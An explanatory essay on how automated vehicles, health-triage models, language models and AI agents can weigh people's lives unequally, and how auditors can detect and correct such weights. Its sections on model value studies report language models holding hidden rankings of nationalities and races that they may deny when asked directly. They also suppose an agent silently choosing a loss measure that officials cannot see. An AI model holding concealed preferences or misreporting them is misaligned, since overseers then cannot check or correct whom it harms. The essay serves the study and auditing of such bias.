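AI systems can count people unequally without a published figure that anyone can object to, whereas a regulator that uses a value of a statistical life has to publish it. An engineer may write unequal weights into a *cost function*, the formula a machine uses to score its possible actions. A developer may train a model on a label that already contains them. A *language model*, which learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, may also pick up a ranking of people that nobody specified.

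Whoever writes a cost function can see the weights in it. Someone can find the weights in a label by comparing it with the ideal target. A language model's ranking of people shows up only when someone tests the finished model.

### Cost functions in automated vehicles

An automated vehicle constantly compares the paths it could take. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a simple formula for doing this when a crash is unavoidable. For each path X, the vehicle computes

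Σ s(x) · P(x|X)

summed over everything that might happen, and it takes the path with the lowest total. P(x|X) is the probability of outcome x on that path, and s(x) is the severity of the outcome. Goodall considers severity the most morally difficult part, because it puts deaths, injuries and dents on a single scale.

Suppose a car cannot stop and must hit a lawyer, a cleaner or a retired cyclist. A disabling injury would cost $100,000 in medical care for any of them. A court would award each of them that sum plus $100,000 for pain. It would also award lost earnings of $5 million to the lawyer, $750,000 to the cleaner and nothing to the cyclist.

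| | Lawyer in a new car | Cleaner in an old car | Retired cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disabling injury | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Property damage | $90,000 | $3,000 | $500 |
| Expected property damage and medical bills | $100,000 | $33,000 | $60,500 |
| Expected damages for the injury | $520,000 | $285,000 | $120,000 |

If the car's objective is to minimize injuries, it will hit the lawyer, whose new car gives the best protection. If the objective is to minimize the total cost of damage, it will hit the cleaner, whose old car is cheap to replace. If the objective is to minimize expected liability, it will hit the cyclist, who is six times as likely as the lawyer to end up disabled but has no earnings to lose.

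A car has no data on people's incomes, but its software could estimate them roughly from the model of the other vehicle or average earnings in the neighbourhood. A manufacturer that pays its own claims would have the same financial reason to do this as the bus company had to move its older buses. No source discussed here shows a manufacturer doing it.

Goodall objects to measuring harm with insurers' damage estimates, because a car would then hit the cheaper of two vehicles. He also objects that a car minimizing injuries would sometimes penalize people for protecting themselves, by hitting the vehicle with the higher safety rating or a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who has also used the helmet example, compares software that makes such choices to a weapon's targeting system.

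The lawyer in the example could make this complaint even though an injury-minimizing car gives everyone's injury the same weight.

Age and sex also affect a person's chance of dying in a crash. According to figures Goodall quotes, if a man and a woman of similar age drive the two cars in a crash, the woman is 28% more likely to die. A driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as a driver of 20. A car that used facial recognition to minimize deaths would therefore tend to steer towards young men.

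### The German rule

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry said that software must not distinguish between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The same rule, its ninth, also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A separate rule requires vehicles to accept damage to property if this prevents injury to a person. In 2021 Germany banned weighing lives by personal characteristics in its law on driverless vehicles.

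Together these rules would exclude two of the objectives in the table. Total damage cost lets an expensive car outweigh a person's injury, and expected liability depends on the victim's age and earnings. How the rules apply to minimizing injuries is less clear. They bar the car from using the fact that the cyclist is retired, but a bicycle is not obviously a personal feature, so the car could presumably take into account that cyclists are easily hurt.

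Goodall's own proposal starts with rules most people accept: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. If either path would injure someone, he wants a separate safety measure that does not rely on insurance figures. He suggests starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine, such as when choosing who receives an organ. These estimates can favour younger or healthier people, which would conflict with the German rule.

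### What published cost functions count

Several cost functions published since 2023 sort people by where they are on the road. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) assigns a risk value to each road user on each path and minimizes the overall cost. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (2024) multiplies the probability of each collision by the estimated damage. Its function also accounts for vulnerable groups and includes a term that limits the worst outcome.

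*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares two versions of a vehicle. The "selfish" version counts only the risk to itself, so everyone outside the vehicle has a weight of zero. The "ethical" version counts the risk to everyone and adds a penalty when some people face much more risk than others. It weights all road users equally, but an engineer could give vulnerable ones, such as pedestrians, more weight.

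Even a planner that gives people equal weights has to estimate the risk to each of them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that recent planners calculate risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view. It proposes a planner that can switch to any other road user's point of view, and in tests the calculated risk generally changed with the point of view.

In ordinary driving, the weights in these functions would mainly affect how a car distributes small risks, and would seldom determine whom it hits. For example, they would affect how much room the car leaves a cyclist when passing between the bicycle and a line of parked cars.

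These are research designs, and manufacturers may use something else. An engineer can find an unequal weight by reading a written cost function, and Goodall wants the standards for such functions to be public so that outsiders can check too. He warns that unequal weights are much harder to find if a neural network learns from examples how to behave in a crash. A manufacturer could then hide a preference for its own passengers, and people might discover it only by analysing crashes over many years.

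### Labels and emergency triage

The person who chooses a model's label is best placed to notice unequal weights in it, but in the health-cost case outside researchers had to point out the mistake.

Emergency departments could repeat this mistake by training a model to predict the scores nurses give arriving patients. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need a doctor immediately to 5 for those who need no tests or treatment. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis of more than five million visits in which staff misclassified about a third of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority. A model trained on these scores would learn the same errors.

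Zhang's own experiment tested whether details that should not affect urgency would change the ratings given by an existing language model, gpt-4o-mini. Zhang chose 32 details, including the patient's insurance, first language, neighbourhood and time of arrival, and wrote two contrasting sentences about each. For insurance, one sentence described a patient with comprehensive private cover and the other an uninsured patient who had put off care because of the cost.

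Zhang took 220 visits from a Boston hospital's records and asked the model to rate each one without an added sentence, then with each of the two sentences for a given detail. The patient's complaint, vital signs, age, race and sex stayed the same. The two sentences produced significantly different average ratings for 24 of the 32 details. Chance could probably explain a few of those differences, but not 24. Some details also moved the ratings in the same direction whichever sentence Zhang used, as if the model were responding to the topic and not to what the sentence said about it.

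The model rated patients as more urgent if they had come by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients with equally urgent cases. A model that relied on ambulance arrival could therefore put White patients ahead even if the hospital deleted race from the description.

The two sentences differed in more than the means of transport, which weakens this result. One patient drove in after recognising the symptoms promptly, and the other came by ambulance after delays. A nurse might reasonably worry about the delay. Several other details, such as a discharge from hospital within the past two weeks, could also matter medically. The study does not show that disadvantaged patients generally fare worse, because the less favourable sentence could raise a patient's priority.

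Zhang tested only one small model, which was already well behind the best ones by January 2026. The experiment also cannot show what in the training data caused the shifts. But any hospital could repeat the experiment on a model before using it, without access to the training data.

### How language models trade off lives

Nobody deliberately trained GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the best-known result of this kind, to rank nationalities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices are coherent enough to count as values. They made each model choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair many times, and in both orders because models often favour the first option.

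From the answers they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities they fitted for GPT-4o correctly predicted 92% of the choices they had set aside for testing. For a simulated model that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%.

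To compare lives, they varied both the number of people saved from a terminal illness and the country those people came from. For each country X they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

where N is the number of people. They then worked out how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks about it directly.

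The size of these ratios depends on more than the model's preference between countries. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, then the number of people from X who are worth one person from Y is

e^((b_Y − b_X) / a)

Suppose the gap between b_Y and b_X is 0.46. The ratio is then about 1.6 if the slope is 1 and about 10 if the slope is 0.2. A low slope means the model's choices hardly change when the number of lives goes from 100 to 1,000. So a ratio of 10 could reflect either a strong preference for one country or a mild preference combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives.

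### Does the ranking survive a change of wording?

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, with different phrasing and labels, and inside long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly each time, so the answers were not random. But a high correlation across many very different outcomes can hide large changes in a few comparisons between countries.

Forcing the model to choose had a much larger effect. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about pairs of the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair.

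Khan and colleagues conclude that the original ranking may come from the design of the test. A defender of the ranking might argue that developers would train a model to answer "No preference", and that a forced choice shows whom the model favors when it has to choose. This argument has some merit, since an ambulance service with only one ambulance has to decide where to send it. But the service could save the larger number of people or choose at random, and the forced question about two countries offers neither rule as an answer.

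The original questions also asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. A model could treat this as a question about which piece of news is better. When a rerun of the released code stated the deaths explicitly, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to about 1.7. Letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much closer to one.

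Other experiments have found the same sensitivity. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* repeated a test in which models decide which group of people should survive, and found that small changes to the prompt substantially changed their preferences. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) asked six models to attach a gender to phrases that didn't indicate one. Two models answered "girl" more than 80% of the time when they had to choose a gender, but most models chose "can't tell" when that was an option.

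A neutral option does not explain every bias, though. In a separate part of *When the Top Answer Decides*, the six models rated how acceptable it would be to use violence for a greater good. They rated violence against a man as more acceptable than violence against a woman in all 120 combinations of model, act and stakes. Some gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.03 points.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, questioned whether the choices are consistent enough to count as values. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the original set, wrote six better or worse versions of each, and compared the original and all six versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

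OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the comparisons when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it reasoned first. A smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But the results cast doubt on the claim that values become more coherent as models improve. They also suggest that tests without reasoning exaggerate how erratic a model would be in careful use.

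### Newer models

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium reran the original code on newer models without letting them reason. GPT-4o's ranking of countries did not hold across these models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to it, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the highest-ranked nationality only 33% above the lowest. GPT-5's valuations were almost perfectly equal when the questions were about deaths.

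The results for race were more consistent and more extreme. Most models valued White lives far below others, and GPT-5 valued them about a twentieth as much. But the unit of harm made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave results much like GPT-5's when asked about curing terminal illness, but valued White people about half as much as others when asked about quality-adjusted life-years. When asked about deaths, it ranked Middle Eastern people below White people, although many of its answers in that version were unusable. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only model that came close to equality on both race and sex.

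A different kind of test found smaller gaps. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and compared how often they decided for and against members of each group. The net result for White people was +2.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −3.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and −3.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. The largest gap among these models was DeepSeek's −15.8 points for Hispanic people. These figures are not on the same scale as exchange rates, but they do not suggest that the models treat any group's interests as nearly worthless.

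The evidence therefore supports the claim that language models can acquire unequal preferences without anyone intending it, but it does not justify quoting any one ratio as the value a model places on a life. None of the tests comparing lives in different countries used the leading models of late 2026. Earlier models differed widely from one another, which is a reason not to assume that today's models share GPT-4o's ranking.

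Nobody could have found these preferences by reading a model's code, and GPT-4o's direct answers might not have revealed them. But people can test for them without a laboratory. Arctotherium paid about $20 to test GPT-5 on 11 countries, though such a test would have been about 100 times as expensive with reasoning.

### When an agent chooses its own measure of loss

An AI *agent* carries out a task in many steps, often by writing and running its own programs. Suppose a city gives an agent its traffic records and tells it to "minimize expected losses" by rebuilding one junction. The instruction doesn't specify a unit. In the earlier example, the agent would choose the junction with minor collisions if it measured losses by repair bills, and the one with broken legs if it used ambulance records. Repair bills may seem natural because they are already in dollars and people often use "losses"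 to mean money. At an insurance company, the word usually means claims.

With an ordinary cost function, an engineer chooses the unit once, and colleagues can review it before anyone uses the system. An agent may choose the unit during the task and choose a different one the next time. It can also combine all the sources of unequal weights, for example by writing a cost function, training a prediction model on whichever label the records contain, and filling the gaps with its own judgment of how bad each injury is. An official who sees only the recommended junction and a total in dollars would have no reason to suspect that the agent had made these choices.

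An agent could also do better than a careless engineer, because a capable model can recognise that a repair bill is a poor measure of the harm from a broken leg and can ask the city what it meant.

None of the studies described here gave an agent such an instruction and recorded which measure it chose. The closest evidence covers only parts of the problem. Some research systems already use a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into scores, which another program tries to maximize. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had models give each item a dollar value based on such a description, and found that their judgments were inconsistent. An agent that had to put dollar values on strangers' injuries might be inconsistent too.

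It is also unclear whether a model's ranking of people would influence its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences between countries, religions, animal species and policies, and could predict about 94% of the choices they had held out for testing. Then they had the models write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

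The models' preferences did not appear to motivate them to write better. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake chose the work written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models how important it was to do well raised the equivalent figure to 76.8%, which shows that they could vary their effort.

This is good evidence that the models don't secretly work harder for some nationalities. It is weaker evidence about the city's agent, which has to decide whom to protect. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' donation advice matched their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising a donor means choosing between possible recipients, so it is closer to choosing a junction than writing an essay is.

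## How can unequal weights be detected?

Suppose a city lets an AI agent schedule its road repairs and tells it to minimize injury claims. Bad roads cause 100 equally serious injuries a year in each of the city's two districts, North and South. People injured in North claim compensation from the city more often than people injured in South, and they receive more when they do.

| | North | South |
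|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year | 100 | 100 |
| Share of injured people who claim | 60% | 20% |
| Average payment | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Claims cost a year | $600,000 | $160,000 |
| Claims cost per injury | $6,000 | $1,600 |

The agent counts an injury in North 3.75 times as much as one in South, a factor of 3 from claiming multiplied by 1.25 from payment. If two repairs cost the same, the agent will choose one that prevents three injuries in North (saving $18,000) over one that prevents 11 in South (saving $17,600).

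How an outsider could detect unequal weights depends on what the city will share. It might share only the agent's instructions, or also records of who was hurt. It might let the outsider run the agent on invented cases, or publish only a list of the roads it repaired.

### With the instructions alone

Anyone who has the instructions can write out the unit in full. "Injury claims" could mean the number of claims, which gives a ratio of 3, or the amount paid, which gives 3.75. An agent may choose the meaning itself during the task, so the reader should also ask for any scoring formula it wrote.

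The next step is to imagine two people with the same injury and trace how much each injury adds to the recorded figure. Two cyclists break a wrist in identical potholes. One knows that the city pays compensation, has a lawyer and earns a good salary. The other has never heard of the scheme, so that injury adds nothing to the figure. The city can run this comparison before the agent schedules any repairs to see who might count for little or nothing.

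Calculating the weights requires more information. The city's claims file lists 60 claims from North and 20 from South, with the average payments, so the factor of 1.25 is easy to calculate. The factor of 3 is harder to calculate because the file omits people who never claimed. A reader with only this file could just as well conclude that North's roads injure three times as many people as South's.

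### With records of who was hurt

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* sets out a procedure for organisations that can get outcome data:

1. List every algorithm in use and make someone responsible for keeping the list up to date.
2. For each algorithm, write down the ideal target and what the algorithm actually predicts. Then check whether people from different groups who have the same score also have the same average on the ideal target.
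3. If they don't, retrain the algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target, or stop using it.
4. Set up permanent rules for documenting and checking future algorithms.

The road agent's ideal target is injuries, and its actual target is claims cost. An auditor would take roads with the same predicted cost and compare their injuries, using hospital or ambulance records. Suppose the agent predicts $48,000 of claims for a road in North and the same for a road in South. The records will show 8 injuries on the North road and 30 on the South road. Dividing 30 by 8 gives 3.75, the ratio of the implied weight of an injury in North to that of an injury in South.

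As with the care-management score, comparing predicted with actual costs would reveal no error, because both roads will cost the city $48,000, as predicted. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that checking a model against a recorded outcome cannot reveal bias in that outcome.

A model can look worse on the proxy because it has learned something closer to the truth. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared a model trained only on residents' reports of problems with one that also learned from city inspectors' ratings. The reports-only model's predictions correlated with the actual reports at 0.54, compared with 0.24 for the combined model. But the combined model was mainly meant to predict the inspectors' ratings. For four types of problem, the reports-only model's correlation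 with those ratings was 0.1 or less.

Even an auditor with injury records can miss the fault by checking only the city-wide total. The city pays $760,000 for 200 injuries, an average of $3,800 each. Dividing each district's claims cost by $3,800 gives an estimate of 158 injuries in North and 42 in South. These estimates add up to the correct total of 200, but they are 58 too high in North and 58 too low in South.

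Modenesi and colleagues found errors that cancelled out in this way in a synthetic version of the care-management data. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35 per patient against an actual 1.36. They then grouped patients whose records were similar in the ways that best predict illness. The score predicted 0.78 too few conditions per patient in the group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up about a third of the data, and too many in the four healthier groups.

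Black patients were more likely to be in the under-predicted group (49% of them, against 33% of White patients), so an error that affected everyone in that group affected Black patients more. Within the group, the score also understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. In the city, the agent might underrate gravel roads everywhere, which would affect South more if it has more of them. Or the agent might underrate a road in South compared with an identical road in North. Better data on gravel would fix only the first problem.

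The same audit found that a model trained to predict cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. An auditor who compared only Black and White patients would have missed this.

### Comparing possible labels on a small sample

The city might have several labels to choose from, such as claims paid, ambulance calls and hospital admissions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing labels before training a full model.

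AEquity uses an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. The analyst trains it separately on each group's records for a given label and measures how quickly its errors shrink as the number of examples grows. From this, the analyst estimates how many examples the network needs, on a scale where each extra point means twice as many. If two groups with the same label get very different values, the label may be selecting different kinds of people from each.

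Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients (3% of the care-management data), half Black and half White. Among patients labeled high-risk by total cost, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), meaning one group needed about 39% more examples than the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant gap, but active chronic conditions produced no clear gap (interval −0.04 to 0.16). Models could predict all three labels about equally well, so comparing accuracy would not have shown which label to avoid.

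The method helps identify which labels to investigate, but a small gap does not prove that a label is fair, and a large gap does not prove that it is faulty. A small gap means that the selected patients' records are about equally hard to learn, which can be true even if one group is more ill than the other. In a national health survey, the gap between Black and White people was 1.00 for deaths within one year and 0.60 for deaths within five. Both labels count deaths without assigning them a monetary value, so the gaps may reflect real differences between the groups. Among low-risk patients in the care-management data, all three labels produced significant gaps, although chronic conditions produced the smallest.

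### When an extra predictor makes the choice worse

Giving the agent more information can make it treat districts less equally. Suppose it starts by ranking roads on their past claims alone, and one road in North and one in South each had 12 claims last year. The two roads get the same score. The city then tells the agent which district each road is in. The agent now predicts $120,000 of claims for the North road and $96,000 for the South road, so it repairs the North road first.

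The agent now predicts costs more accurately. But 12 claims represent about 20 injuries in North and 60 in South, so it has moved the safer road to the front of the queue.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved the general result behind this and their policing example. Let X be the information that both versions of a model use, let Y be the true outcome (here, injuries), and let Ŷ be the prediction of the version with the extra input. Then

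error with the extra input − error without it ≥ −2 · E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

where "error" is the average squared error in predicting Y. The covariance on the right is negative if, among cases with the same X, higher predictions go with lower true outcomes. The right-hand side is then positive, so the extra input must have made the model worse at predicting Y. In the example, among roads with equal past claims, the ones in North have higher predicted costs and fewer injuries.

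Testing both versions against claims would favour the wrong one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be enough to compare two sets of inputs even if too small to train a model. The city could look up hospital records for a few dozen roads and see which version ranks them better.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

Auditors can use a map to find which district a road is in, but claims files seldom record the claimant's race, so auditors often estimate it from names and addresses, as Colorado proposed in its draft rules for insurers.

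If an auditor has to guess people's race, wrong guesses mix the groups together and make the gap between them look smaller. Suppose an injury to a White resident costs the city $6,000 on average and an injury to a Black resident costs $1,600. If a fifth of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other, the auditor will calculate averages of $5,120 and $2,480. The ratio will appear to be about 2.1 instead of 3.75.

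Real errors can also have the opposite effect. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) assigned each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, most of whom had stated their race, the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex. They then guessed everyone's race from first name, surname and address, and measured the racial gaps in premiums again.

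| Extra monthly premium compared with White voters | Using reported race | Using guessed race |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.77 |

About a third of the Black voters were wrongly labelled White, and about a fifth of the people labelled Black were White. Mixing the groups in this way would, by itself, have reduced the measured Black–White gap to $1.71. The gap grew instead because the method guesses race partly from address. It tends to label Black people in mostly White areas as White, so the people it labels Black live disproportionately in mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still too large, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 using reported race.

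The design probably exaggerates this effect, because the zip code helps to determine both the guess and the premium. An insurer's own records would include driving history and other things that vary between neighbours. But an auditor who has only guessed race can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a model can treat guessed groups equally while treating the real groups unequally. Asking people their race, where the law allows it, avoids the problem. A trusted third party could also hold the answers and run the comparison without showing them to the insurer.

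### With the ability to run the agent

Someone who can run the agent but cannot see how it works can test it by describing the same road twice, changing only the district. If the road is likely to cause ten injuries, an agent minimizing claims should score it at $60,000 in North and $16,000 in South. If the city repairs every road that scores above $50,000, it will repair the road in North but not in South.

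*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this idea to recruitment software. For each past decision, the auditor replaces the applicant's protected details, such as sex, with those of the favoured group and runs the software again. The auditor records how much the score changed and flags the case if the applicant crossed the cut-off. The auditor then sorts the flagged cases by the size of the change to get a list of individual decisions to review, which a comparison of group averages cannot provide.

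If the agent uses a language model, the auditor should run each version many times and in several wordings, because rewording a question can greatly change how such models trade off lives.

Deciding what to hold constant is harder. Suppose the file for each road includes its past claims. If the auditor changes the district but leaves the road's 12 past claims in place, the score moves from $96,000 to $120,000. That ratio of 1.25 leaves out the factor of 3, which is hidden in the past claims. To find the full ratio, the auditor has to hold the number of injuries constant and change the past claims to what they would have been in the other district. This requires knowing how often people claim in each district.

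*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses this kind of test on software that perfectly predicts a biased label. When the auditor changes an applicant's apparent sex, the result depends partly on how far the label favours men and how much the edit changes the probability, given the whole application, that the applicant is male. If the rest of the application still reveals the applicant's sex, changing the name may have little effect, and the software may appear fairer than it is.

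A changed score doesn't prove that the label is at fault, because some or all of the change might also have appeared if the software had learned from an unbiased label. For example, if North has harder frosts, its potholes may grow faster, and an agent that counted every injury equally would also have reason to take the district into account.

### With the decisions alone

A resident without access to the agent or the claims file can infer how the agent weighs injuries from the list of completed repairs alone. Suppose all repairs cost the same, and the agent chose one that would prevent three injuries in North over one that would prevent 11 in South. It must count an injury in North at least 3.67 times as much as one in South (11 ÷ 3). If it also chose to prevent four injuries in South rather than one in North, it must count an injury in North at most four times as much.

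Only close choices are this informative. A thousand cases in which the better repair also saved more in claims would barely narrow the range.

Björkegren and colleagues inferred weights from the whole ranking of households in PROGRESA, the Mexican anti-poverty programme. Their method finds the weights that would make the official ranking most likely, given each household's estimated benefit and some random error. It can also show how the weights change when the ranking rules are revised. Under the 2003 revision, the weight of indigenous households was no longer distinguishable from that of others.

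Estimating the benefits is the difficult part. PROGRESA started early in 320 villages chosen at random from 506, which allowed a fair comparison with the rest. Cities do not usually repair roads in random order, so the resident would have to use engineers' estimates of how many injuries each repair prevents. If the agent overestimates the benefits of repairs in North, it will choose more of them, and the resident will mistake that error for a higher weight on people in North.

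The results also depend on which characteristics the analyst includes. Björkegren and colleagues warn that if officials favour one race and the analysis leaves race out, the bias can show up as a preference for households at a certain income level. Even with a sample of 6,642 households, the estimates were too imprecise to establish how much weight the ranking gave to a child's health compared with the family's spending.

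This test also requires someone to keep collecting data after the agent starts work. Nakagomi (2026), in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, points out that the EU's fundamental rights assessment and Canada's algorithmic impact assessment mostly examine a system before or at its launch. Neither systematically tracks how the system's health effects differ between groups after launch.

### Finding a better measure of harm

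All these tests depend on a measure of harm that is less distorted than claims. The auditor needs injury records to compare roads with equal scores, and must know that two invented cases involve equal harm before comparing the agent's responses to them. The resident needs to know how many injuries each repair would prevent. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

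The better measure doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose ambulance records include 90 of the 100 injuries in North and 70 of the 100 in South. The auditor would calculate a claims cost of $6,667 per injury in North and $2,286 in South, a ratio of 2.9. This understates the true ratio of 3.75 but leaves little doubt that the agent favours North.

Sometimes the distorted records themselves contain a clue. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, estimated how quickly New Yorkers report damaged street trees without knowing when the damage happened. They used duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people in that area report something that is certainly there. Under their assumption that reports arrive at a steady average rate,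 the estimate is

reporting rate = further reports / total days between first report and inspection

If North's potholes attracted 150 further reports over 500 days of waiting, the rate would be 0.3 a day, and a new pothole would go unreported for about 3.3 days on average. With 50 further reports over 500 days in South, the average delay would be 10 days.

Liu and colleagues found gaps of this size in New York, where people reported similar problems three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more White residents. They also proved that, without the duplicates, no one could tell from the reports whether an area had few problems or people there seldom reported them.

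*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) used location instead. Floods spread across neighbouring streets, so an area with no reports has probably flooded too if many areas around it have.

Neither method can measure injury claims directly. Each injured person normally claims only once, so there are no duplicates, and a broken wrist on one street is little evidence of injuries on the next. But if South's potholes are reported slowly, that would be a reason to doubt that its roads are safe just because it has few claims. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which looks for biased labels in images without knowing the correct ones, recommends treating such measures as signs of possible bias rather than estimates of the true error.

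### What an auditor can conclude without one

If nobody can count the injuries, the auditor can still use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how inaccurate the claims data would have to be for the agent's choice to be wrong. Suppose the agent is choosing between two programmes of equal cost, one that would prevent 10% of injuries in North and one that would prevent 15% of injuries in South. North's programme would avoid six claims worth $60,000 and South's would avoid three worth $24,000, so the agent chooses North's.

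The auditor does not know how much more likely an injured person is to file a claim in North than in South, but can try several values.

| How many times as likely people are to claim in North | Implied weight of an injury in North compared with South | Injuries prevented in South for each one prevented in North |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.5 |

The break-even value is 2. The agent's choice prevents more injuries if people in North are less than twice as likely to claim as people in South. If they are more than twice as likely, the city should have chosen South. The table is calculated as if injuries were equally serious in both districts. If injuries in North are 25% worse, the gap in payments is justified and the break-even value rises to 2.5.

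The auditor then has to judge which values are plausible. A threefold gap like the one in New York would be enough to reverse the decision, but reporting a damaged tree takes much less effort than filing an injury claim, so the gap in claiming could be larger or smaller.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did a similar analysis of their policing example, simulating reoffending after 25,918 felony arrests under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the location of the arrest gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) provides a general framework for such calculations, covering both proxy labels and records that leave some people out.

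Sensitivity analysis can show that the city's choice is defensible only if people in North are less than about twice as likely to claim, but it cannot establish that the agent values them more. A survey of a few hundred injured people in each district would probably be enough to find out whether the difference in claiming is that small.

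## How can a harm objective be written to avoid unequal weights?

If a survey confirms that injured people in South claim a third as often as those in North, the city will have to change what its road agent minimizes. Let A be the set of roads the agent repairs, and let n_N(A) and n_S(A) be the injuries that would remain each year in North and South. An injury costs the city an average of $6,000 in claims in North and $1,600 in South, so at present the agent minimizes

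6,000 · n_N(A) + 1,600 · n_S(A)

Suppose the city can afford two of four equally priced road repairs. Each would prevent every injury on its road, and we assume for now that all injuries are equally serious.

| Road | District | Injuries prevented a year | Injury claims avoided | Car damage avoided | Regular users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Road | North | 5 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 10,000 |
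| Birch Lane | North | 4 | $24,000 | $5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cedar Road | South | 9 | $14,400 | $5,000 | 20,000 |
| Dale Street | South | 7 | $11,200 | $5,000 | 15,000 |

The agent repairs Alder Road and Birch Lane, which prevents nine injuries.

### Counting injuries instead of claims

The most direct remedy is to minimize injuries, using hospital or ambulance records:

n_N(A) + n_S(A)

The agent now repairs Cedar Road and Dale Street, which prevents 16 injuries. Having the care-management software predict illness instead of spending is the same kind of change.

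The city has to pay for the records, and they can be biased too. If they include 90% of injuries in North and 70% in South, the agent will count 6.3 injuries on Cedar, 4.9 on Dale and 4.5 on Alder, so it will still choose Cedar and Dale. But if they include only 60% of South's injuries, Dale's figure falls to 4.2 and the agent will choose Alder instead of Dale.

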